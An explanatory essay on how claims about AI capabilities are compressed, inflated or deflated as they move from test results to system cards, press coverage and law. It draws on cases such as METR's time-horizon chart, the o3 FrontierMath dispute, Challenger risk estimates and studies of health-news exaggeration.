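# How AI capability claims change between researchers, executives and policymakers

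## How a capability claim travels and where its uncertainty is lost

A capability claim is a statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something specific, under conditions that the speaker may or may not state. Developers make such claims about their products, researchers about the models they test, and legislators about technologies they want to fund or restrict. Most of these claims start from a measurement. Someone gave a model a set of tasks, counted the successes and recorded the result along with the conditions: which tasks, how many attempts, what tools and how much human help. By the time a senator or minister repeats the result, it is often a single sentence that leaves out those conditions.

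A common case begins with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. People then retell the score as a claim that the model understands language. That claim is a theory about why the model did well on those questions in that format, and it can be wrong even if the score is accurate. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) gives this move from score to understanding as an example of AI hype, which it defines as any performance claim, capability narrative or system description without rigorous empirical or theoretical support. It cites BERT, an early language model from Google that did well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao later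 traced BERT's score to statistical cues in the test data. Models have improved enormously since then, but a higher score alone still doesn't justify saying that a model understands language.

Thais's definition covers only overstatement. But a claim that understates the capabilities a model showed in tests is just as wrong, and a government that believes it may prepare too late.

### The stages

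A claim about a new model typically passes through six stages on its way to a statute.

| Stage | Who speaks | To whom | In what document | Working from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Evaluators, inside the developer or outside it | Colleagues | Logs, result tables, a technical write-up | The model's own outputs |
| System card | The developer's research and safety staff | Specialists, outside testers, reporters | The report on tests, risks and safeguards that comes out with the model | The evaluators' write-ups |
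| Launch | Product and communications staff | Customers and the press | A blog post, a chart, a press briefing | Selected results |
| Leadership | The chief executive and other executives | The board, investors, the public | Board papers, interviews, essays | Summaries from staff |
| Hearing | Executives, officials, invited experts | Legislators | Written testimony and spoken answers | Briefing notes |
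| Law | Legislators, ministers and their staff | Everyone the law binds | Findings, definitions and thresholds in a bill or order | Testimony, reports, news coverage |

In practice, claims skip stages and return to earlier ones. An executive may announce a result before the system card is published, and a legislative aide may copy a line from a launch post into a briefing. Thais describes a loop in which technical development, media coverage, public perception and regulation influence one another, so a law or a headline can change what developers test next.

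The last column of the table shows most of the reason uncertainty gets lost. Evaluators who doubt a result can recheck the transcripts. A witness at a hearing may be three or four documents away from anyone who has read a transcript, and a legislator who quotes the witness is one step further away.

### Compression, inflation and deflation

Suppose evaluators give a model 100 tasks, each requiring a working exploit (code that turns a software flaw into unauthorised action), and it succeeds on 40. This result has several qualifiers. The flaws are already public, an engineer has set up each target, and the model gets ten attempts per task. The 95% confidence interval, a range of success rates compatible with the data at that level, is also a qualifier, and runs from about 30% to 50%.

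Compression is the loss of qualifiers as people shorten a claim. For example, "The model wrote working exploits for 40% of the flaws" omits the ten attempts, the engineer's help and the range. Nobody can avoid compressing claims, and doing so can make a model sound either better or worse than it is. Omitting the ten attempts makes the model sound more dependable than it was. If the evaluators had allowed only one attempt and no tools, omitting that would make the model sound weaker than it may be, because readers would assume the score showed the best it could do.

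Inflation means restating a result more strongly than the evidence supports. An example is "the model can break into computer systems", when the tests used known flaws on prepared targets and involved no defended system. Deflation means restating a result more weakly than the evidence supports, as in "the model fails more often than it succeeds, so it is of no use to attackers." The failure rate is accurate, but the added conclusion is a poor one, since an attacker who can try again doesn't need a tool that works every time. Claims about self-driving cars have been both inflated and deflated. Thais quotes Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, calling self-driving almost a solved problem in 2015, and a 2022 verdict that self-driving cars were "going nowhere", which driverless taxi services have since made out of date.

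All these terms describe a gap between a statement and the evidence behind it, which a reader can often find by comparing two documents. Honest error is different, because if the test itself was bad, every later speaker can repeat the result accurately and still be wrong. Thais gives the example of disease-prediction tools that learn from one hospital's images and may not work at another. Lying depends on what the speaker knows, so comparing documents will seldom be enough to prove it. Thais recounts that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in pictures, to get better figures for its marketing. Somebody who inflates a claim, however, may fully believe it, and the way organisations handle information makes this easy.

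### Uncertainty absorption

The organisation theorists March and Simon call this mechanism "uncertainty absorption" (*Organizations*, 2nd ed., 1993; first published 1958). It happens when people draw conclusions from a body of evidence and then pass on the conclusions instead of the evidence. The recipient gets something short and usable but cannot see how firm it is, so they must rely mostly on trust in the sender, and the next recipient must trust them both.

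Organisations summarise information on purpose. Huber's (1986) research review, *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval*, describes how staff routinely replace large sets of numbers with averages or exceptions, and long reports with recommendations. Chief executives could not do their jobs otherwise. In their chapter on information environments, Huber and Richard Daft argue that summarising tends to preserve the original content. They also warn that researchers have published very little on summaries that worked and a great deal on messages that people distorted, perhaps because a faithful summary makes a dull finding. Anyone who collects examples of distorted claims is drawing on the same skewed literature.

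The distortions have several causes, and few require bad faith. The political scientist Anthony Downs concluded from interviews with administrators that officials passing information upwards exaggerate what is favourable to themselves and play down what is not. Huber lists laboratory and field studies in support. In other experiments, senders softened messages just to spare the receiver distress. People also bend a new message towards what they have already heard, and lose more of its detail when they are overloaded. Subordinates and their superiors feel surest of being understood when the subject is tangible and objective. A test score expressed as a percentage seems tangible and objective, so neither side may notice that drawing conclusions about the world from it requires judgement.

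Huber also repeats a reporter's account from the Vietnam War, in which an American division headquarters told its brigade never to burn down hamlets. The brigade told the battalion not to burn any unless it was absolutely convinced that Viet Cong fighters were inside. The battalion told the infantry company to burn the hamlet if it thought any were there. The company commander ordered the troops to burn it. This is an anecdote, and it concerns an order going down a hierarchy, whereas a capability claim mostly goes up and out. The brigade added an exception, the battalion lowered the standard of proof from conviction to suspicion, and the commander dropped the condition altogether. Because each message resembles the one before it, the reversal is visible only when the first is compared with the last.

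### The certainty trough

If a claim loses its uncertainty as it moves outwards, the people closest to a technology should doubt it more than the people who depend on it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie reached roughly that conclusion from the history of American nuclear missile guidance, which he covered in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) calls it an oversimplification to expect insiders to be the most confident and the ignorant to be fearful. His curve plots uncertainty against distance from where people produce knowledge about the technology. Uncertainty starts fairly high, dips, then climbs above its starting level.

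The people who produced the missiles' accuracy figures, and knew how they had arrived at them, are on the near side of the trough. Those who only used the figures, such as officials who planned around the weapon, are in the dip. People committed to something else are on the far side. A seminar group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), gives the example of Barry Goldwater, the 1964 presidential candidate, who favoured bombers and made the doubtful accuracy of missiles a campaign issue.

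That same post makes a good objection to the curve. Its horizontal axis is supposed to measure closeness, but Goldwater is at the far end because of his politics, namely which weapon he wanted and his run for president. The axis therefore combines two variables. The history of the missiles supports this objection, since doubts about accuracy had no fixed political direction. *Reading Response* (Loukissas, 2006), a short commentary on MacKenzie's book, points out that people used the same uncertainty to argue for manned bombers, for cancelling the MX missile, for radio guidance and for bigger warheads.

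Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them, raises a more damaging problem. In that field, it is hard to separate the people who make a model from the people who use it, and knowledge is produced in several places at once. Lahsen also found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at seeing the flaws in their own models. If so, the people closest to a model aren't reliably as uncertain about it as the curve suggests, and asking the people who built it is weaker advice than it sounds.

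Both objections apply to AI. A laboratory's chief executive may help make the technology, sell it and rely on other people's summaries of it. The staff who train a model are often not the staff who test it. People on the far side also differ, since some opponents of AI companies think the models are overrated while others are alarmed because they believe the strongest claims. Thais, drawing on surveys of AI researchers, adds that they often take a system's predictions at face value and understand little about their uncertainty, which is not what the trough predicts for people on the near side. The trough is best taken as a reason to ask how close a speaker is to the evidence, and what the speaker wants, before giving any weight to how confident the speaker sounds.

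### Engineers and managers at NASA

The best-known numerical example of such a gap comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that at management's rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

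The range safety officer had studied the record of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights and counted 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets, since the count included the early failures of new designs. With great care the rate might fall below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials answered that these rockets had carried no people. In one document, the agency argued that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The sentence came from a safety analysis for missions that would carry a plutonium power supply, so its readers needed an actual estimate of the risk.

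Feynman's figures for the main engines show that engineers disagreed with one another as well as with managers, although people usually tell the story as engineers against managers. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated the chance of engine failure at 1 in 300. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, said 1 in 10,000. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable, and management again said 1 in 100,000. Rocketdyne's engineers were closer in ratio to the managers than to the engineers at Marshall. They were also the closest to the hardware, which was their employer's product. Feynman gathered some of the evidence in informal interviews after the disaster, so the numbers are not a survey of opinion at NASA.

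Later events favour the pessimists. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If the true risk per flight had been 1 in 100, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

Feynman left the managers' motive open. In the appendix, he accuses management of exaggerating "to the point of fantasy", for internal or external consumption. In its closing passage, part of which the website Laboratorium (2003) reprints, he allows that managers may have sincerely believed their figure, which he says would show an almost incredible lack of communication with their own engineers. Which explanation was right made no difference to the ordinary citizens whom NASA encouraged to fly, who had to rely on the figure.

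### Papers, press releases and news

Challenger is a single case, remembered because it ended in disaster. Research on health news comes closer to measuring how often claims are exaggerated. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011, along with the journal papers behind them and 668 news stories. They looked for statements that went further than the paper in any of three ways: advice to readers, causal claims from studies that had only found a correlation, and conclusions about people from research on animals, cells or simulations. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale, on which "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks well below "drinking wine increases cancer risk".

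Each kind of exaggeration appeared in between a third and two-fifths of the relevant releases. News stories usually followed the releases. When a release inflated a causal claim, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when the release kept to the paper.

*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the exercise on 348 releases from 2014 and 2015, this time with two people coding every item. The pattern held for causal claims and for conclusions about people, but disappeared for advice.

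| Kind of exaggeration | Study | Releases containing it | News containing it when the release did | News containing it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Sumner and colleagues | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | Bratton and colleagues | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Causal claims | Sumner and colleagues | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Causal claims | Bratton and colleagues | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Conclusions about people | Sumner and colleagues | 36% | 86% | 10% |
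| Conclusions about people | Bratton and colleagues | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The failure on advice probably reflects the coding more than journalists' behaviour. If a paper linked chocolate with a lower risk of disease and a press officer added a warning not to overindulge, the coding rules classed the warning as exaggerated advice. Bratton and colleagues concede that no single rule for advice works well. Anyone who sorts AI claims into inflated and accurate will have the same problem, because an addition can be responsible.

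Both studies are observational, so neither can show that an inflated release causes an inflated story. A paper with a tempting result might lead the press officer and the reporter to the same overstatement independently. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge this but give reasons to doubt that it is the whole explanation. Earlier research points to press releases as the main source of science news, and the quotations and study details in the stories fit that. The studies do show where in the sequence the exaggeration first appears. Multiplying the 2011 rates by the number of stories in each group suggests that 70 to 85% of the exaggerated stories followed a release that already contained the exaggeration. Much of the loss therefore happened before any journalist was involved, in releases that scientists usually approve. Journalists also contributed, since 10 to 18% of the stories that followed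 a restrained release were exaggerated.

Exaggeration also seems to have won the universities little extra coverage. In 2011, 57% of the releases with inflated causal claims got some coverage, against 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The replication found no significant advantage either. But a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite found exaggerated releases about 1.5 times as likely to reach the news, so the question is still open. None of these comparisons shows how a given release would have done if its author had toned it down.

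The comparison with AI is loose in one important respect, which is the baseline. Sumner's team used the peer-reviewed paper, without assuming that it was right. For a new AI model, the closest equivalent is often a document from the company that built the model, ran many of the tests and is about to sell it. Claims may therefore already be inflated or deflated in the text that everyone later treats as the original. The studies also counted only statements that went beyond the paper, so they give no rate for deflation.

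### Questions for every stage

The same few questions apply to a system card, a launch post, a board paper or a line of testimony. Another claim from Feynman's appendix provides an example to try them on. Before Challenger's last flight, officials considered the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. Hot gas had eroded a ring on an earlier flight, but the officials declared that there was still "a safety factor of three".

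1. What did anyone test? In an experiment, a ring failed only after someone had cut it to a depth of one full radius. The erosion on the earlier flight had gone one-third as deep. The "three" is the ratio of those two depths.
2. Under what conditions? The experiment used a cut in a ring. In flight the damage came from a jet of hot gas, whose strength depended on holes that formed unpredictably in the surrounding putty.
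3. How sure were the testers? Their formula for predicting erosion was a curve fitted to scattered data, with some points at twice the predicted value and some at half of it. Erosion varied from flight to flight and from joint to joint, and nobody understood why.
4. Who restated the result, and for what purpose? Officials did, while deciding whether the shuttle was fit to fly.
5. What changed on the way? Both depths came through accurately. But engineers use "safety factor" for the spare strength of a part that is working as designed, and the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. A sign that the joint was failing had become a measure of how safe it was.

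## Checking the measurement behind a claim

An AI score, like NASA's "safety factor of three", can rest on accurate measurements and still mislead. Checking a score therefore means finding out the conditions of the test, then asking whether success on that test is evidence of the claimed ability.

The test conditions are usually on record somewhere. A reader needs the set of tasks, the elicitation (the prompts, tools and computing time that testers used to get the model's best performance), the success rate, the number of attempts at each task and the error range. If the error range is missing, a reader can easily estimate it. When a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. A score of 80% on 448 questions gives a range of roughly 76% to 84%.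 This range accounts only for chance in which questions were included, not for wrong answer keys or questions that were in the model's training data.

Readers will often have to do this calculation themselves. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, examined 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% of these papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

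The 29 expert reviewers also examined what each test was meant to measure. About 78% of the papers defined the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured that ability. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% included some questions chosen because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that pupils take without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle, so a good score is weak evidence of skill at calculating with harder numbers.

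These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The review also covers academic papers, and many of their benchmarks never appear in a product launch.

### From a score to an ability

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a test score. It depends on the claim as well as the test, so the same benchmark can support one claim well and another poorly. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford brief for policymakers by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), sets out a three-step check. The first step is to decide whether the claim is about something measurable, such as accuracy at arithmetic, or something abstract, such as intelligence. The second is to state the claim in full, and the third is to ask whether the evidence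 supports it. High marks on a standardised mathematics test are decent evidence that a model can serve as a calculator, but much weaker evidence that it is intelligent.

The brief's main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs get only 65% of them right. According to the brief, a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer questions of this kind in those three sciences. Supporting the broader claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences would also require testing it in other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and on questions with open-ended answers. The score gives little support to the claim that the model has general graduate-level reasoning. The brief's five kinds of validity help identify what evidence is missing.

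| Kind of validity | Question to ask | What the general-reasoning claim would need |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Many types of reasoning, beyond science questions |
| Criterion | Does it agree with a standard that people already trust? | Comparison with established tests of reasoning |
| Construct | Does it measure the ability itself? | Evidence that GPQA draws on the same abilities as reasoning in general |
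| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Success on, say, logic puzzles or philosophical arguments |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Guidance that stops readers from assuming general expertise |

The brief describes its ratings as subjective, and they leave open whether the models can reason. Taking the brief as proof that they can't would understate the result, since a lack of evidence for an ability is not evidence against it.

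In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested benchmark labels statistically by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. But rankings on capability benchmarks often agreed about as well across labels as within them, so a "reasoning" score may largely reflect how good a model is overall.

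Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Tests with the same label often disagreed, which could mean that some are bad tests or that a word like "bias" covers several different things. The model rankings from one bias test, BBQ-accuracy, were closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, it is often the only bias benchmark that developers report in recent commercial releases. A good bias score in a launch document may therefore mean mainly that the model is capable. The study used single questions and answers, so its findings don't directly apply to tests in which a model works through a long task with tools.

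### How METR computes a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, publishes a widely shared chart of AI "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data between formats, with only examples to go by, was a task of about an hour. Making a financial testing tool run 30 times faster was an eight-hour task.

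METR first timed professionals, who had about five years' relevant experience on average, and defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable time. Each model then tried each task about eight times. A program marked every attempt, and METR counted it as a success or a failure. Partial progress on the hardest tasks usually counted as failure.

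The last step fits a curve for each model:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half. The fitting procedure picks the *h* and β that best match the model's record of successes and failures.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, had a horizon of 59 minutes (the abstract says around 50), but it succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 1. On that curve, the model would complete about a third of two-hour tasks and 11% of eight-hour ones, and it would still fail about 8% of five-minute tasks. So a model with a one-hour horizon can complete some longer tasks, and shorter tasks aren't necessarily safe to hand over to it.

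Kwa and colleagues estimated the error range with a bootstrap. They resampled their own data 10,000 times, drawing first groups of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts, and recalculated the horizon each time. The error range covers the middle 95% of the results. They also fitted a line through the horizons of models released from 2019 to early 2025. The horizon doubled about every seven months (212 days, with an error range of 171 to 249 days).

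### "AI can work for five hours"

METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper bound is about eleven times the lower. The introduction to AXRP's *47 – David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode with one of the paper's authors, gives the figure as 4 hours 50 minutes. Rounding by a minute is harmless, but the sentence omits the interval, so a listener would probably assume the figure is accurate to within a few minutes.

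Another main author wrote a list of common misreadings, which METR published about nine months after the paper. This author had no idea whether the model's "true" horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The list can be used to challenge almost every word of the sentence "AI can work for five hours."

| Words in the claim | What METR measured |
|---|---|
| "AI" | One model, with the tools METR gave it |
| "can" | An even chance of success at that length |
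| "work" | Self-contained software and research tasks that a program can mark |
| "for" | How long the task takes a skilled human; the model usually finishes much sooner |
| "five hours" | A best estimate inside a range from under two hours to over twenty |

A model's horizon depends heavily on the kind of work. When METR applied the same method to other kinds of work, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar, but those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. The author estimates that a slightly earlier model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

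The measured time also depends on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held for Opus 4.5's tasks, "five hours" would be between about 15 minutes and an hour for a person who already knew the code. This is a rough guess because the comparison covered only five problems, but it is a large correction to a number that people quote to the minute.

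The figure also doesn't justify delegating every task shorter than five hours, though a manager might read it that way. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR can't measure horizons at that level. By one estimate, measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no marking errors. Even the 80% horizon is not a fully separate measurement, because it comes from the same two-parameter curve. As a result, a model that gets better at the hardest tasks can appear to get worse at the easy ones.

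Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) misstated the trend when it reported that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The length of certain software tasks AI could complete was doubling. METR's author says that doubling this length does not double the amount of work people can automate, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take longer to sort out. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* is hostile to the chart but grants that the paper never claimed to cover tasks in general; social media posts made that claim.

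Some corrections raise the estimate of what a model can do. METR put limited effort into elicitation, spending two to three weeks of an engineer's time on each of the two models it worked on hardest. Kwa and colleagues therefore call their results a reasonable lower bound. They also found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged, so much more could have been spent on computing, perhaps with better results. "AI can work for five hours" overstates the model's reliability and the range of work it could do, but it may understate the best performance someone could have got from it.

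### How much of the chart survives criticism

The person who wrote METR's list still stands by the estimated growth rate. The paper was meant to estimate how fast models' horizons grow and to project when they would reach a month of human work (about 2030 on the original trend). The exact horizon of any one model mattered much less.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the data are too weak to support even this. METR recruited its human testers mainly through its employees' professional networks, and there were only about three successful attempts per task. It paid testers by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so an average tester earned more by going slowly. About a third of the tasks in the main set had public solutions that a model could have seen in training. The published intervals treat the human times as exact, so they leave out one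 of the largest sources of uncertainty.

Witkin also points out that no model in the paper succeeded on more than 30% of the "messier" half of the tasks, which had more of the complications of real work. That is a fair warning about the headline, but the 30% figure combines tasks of all lengths. Kwa and colleagues report that success on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points from 2023 to 2025, for both messier and cleaner tasks.

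*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included. The intervals for individual models widened by 14%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Including failed human attempts, which METR had left out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Witkin argues that the human times are too long, but leaving out the failed attempts makes them too short, so the known biases partly offset each other.

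One part of Witkin's argument has not been refuted. An error that affects every task equally shifts the line without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length changes the slope too. Specialists might shorten the completion times of long tasks far more than those of short ones. ErnestScribbler could not test a related possibility, that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. METR's author concedes that most of the longer tasks have no human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

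The unit is also a problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

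Witkin's conclusion that nobody can draw anything meaningful from the chart seems too strong, because reanalysis changes the doubling time little. The evidence is good for rapid growth on tasks like METR's, but poor for estimating any one model's horizon to within a factor of two, and even poorer for estimating how much of a software engineer's job the model could do.

### Where the figures stood in November 2026

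METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that by early 2026 the original test was running out of hard tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less. METR had revised the set, but the next model nearly exhausted it anyway. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66. Only 19 tasks in the set were longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once but only four reliably.

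Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In March she raised that to more than 100. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure is close to Cotra's January forecast, but she was forecasting for the older kind of task, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

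The update also includes work that is harder to mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On coding and optimisation tasks, by contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested, and they were improving on the hard-to-mark tasks too. A speaker could accurately describe the same update as "AI beats experts" or "AI can't do research", so the listener would need to know which tasks were involved. The Newsroom America summary also wrongly attributes a four-month doubling time to the original chart, whereas the 2025 paper put it at seven months.

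How far these horizons apply to ordinary work is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam estimated the METR horizons from a different index, and some of the tasks that staff gave the models may have been impossible. But only a very large error could account for a gap of more than thirtyfold, and the direction of the gap is consistent with METR's own warnings about messy tasks.

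### o3 and FrontierMath

A 2025 dispute over one benchmark score was largely about elicitation. FrontierMath is a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved over 25% of them, far more than any other model. Epoch tested the released version and published a score of about 10% on 18 April 2025. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that the model had performed worse than OpenAI originally stated.

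OpenAI had stated a condition for its claim. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said that o3 passed 25% with aggressive test-time computing, meaning that the model could use a great deal of computing on each problem (Dataconomy, 2025). The results that OpenAI published in December also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. People repeated the higher score, although both were available from the start.

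Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing, better supporting software (a "scaffold") or a different set of problems, with 180 from an early version of the benchmark where Epoch used 290 from a later one. The different problems alone don't explain the gap between OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10%. A quarter of 180 is 45 problems, whereas a tenth of 290 is 29. If the later version kept most of the earlier problems, a model that could still solve those 45 would have scored at least 15%. Luck is also unlikely to explain the gap, since the rough 95% intervals (19 to 31%, and 7 to 14%) don't overlap. OpenAI's own explanation, reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025), was that it had tuned the released o3 for speed. If so, the 25% was a real result for a system that customers couldn't use.

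OpenAI had also funded the benchmark, which became public only with the o3 announcement, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* describes. Epoch AI later set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the questions and solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the arrangement. Epoch was also finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

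None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. But when OpenAI announced the record in December 2024, it had most of the answers, and outsiders had no way to rerun the test. The episode is weak evidence of what models can do now. In September 2026, Epoch declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated, meaning the best models score too high for it to tell them apart. The 10% figure is accurate, but it describes a model that newer ones overtook long ago, so it doesn't show that AI is weak at mathematics.

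### Sound numbers, loose words

The o3 case might suggest that developers' scores are generally inflated. Epoch AI checked this for GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, by comparing developers' reported scores with those from its own runs of the same models.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
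| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

Epoch compared the reported scores for eight models with its own. Mistral had published no score, so Epoch used one from a third party that the company endorsed. Among the other seven models, six reported scores were higher than Epoch's. The average difference was only about one point, which could easily be chance, and none of the individual differences is statistically significant. With standard errors of this size, a gap would have to reach about four to six points to be detected, so the comparison rules out large inflation of scores but not slight inflation.

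Epoch's result covers one model per developer on one benchmark, GPQA. Outsiders can run GPQA themselves, so a company that inflated its score would risk somebody noticing within days. That risk is lower with developers' private tests and benchmarks with secret questions, so Epoch's result is best read as evidence about scores that other people can check.

For those scores, the wording of a claim is more likely to mislead than the number. Epoch's runs support OpenAI's 85.7% for GPT-5 as a score on multiple-choice science questions. They don't support the claim that a model reasons like a scientist, because repeating a test doesn't widen what it covers. Even the disputed o3 figure needed only a few more words about the computing used and which version of the model achieved it. A reader with ten minutes to check a claim will therefore usually learn more from comparing its wording with the description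 of the test than from questioning the percentage.

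## Reading a system card

Developers usually describe their tests in the system card they publish with a model. Cards are long, and the one for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, has more than 100 pages. Most people hear only which safety category the company chose for the model. That category is a decision about safeguards, but people can easily mistake it for a test result.

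### From test results to a category

In that card, Anthropic explains how it chose the categories. Its safety policy sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which Anthropic must apply stronger safeguards. The safeguards come in numbered sets called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under ASL-2, Anthropic trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and protects it against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 adds security against sophisticated criminals and filters for weapons-related conversations. A model needs ASL-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

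Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested several versions of each model during training and wrote a report. A second internal team wrote a critique of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read both documents and made the decision. The red team's report included the best score that any version had achieved, whereas the public card mostly gives scores for the released version. A reader of the card may therefore see lower scores than the decision-makers saw.

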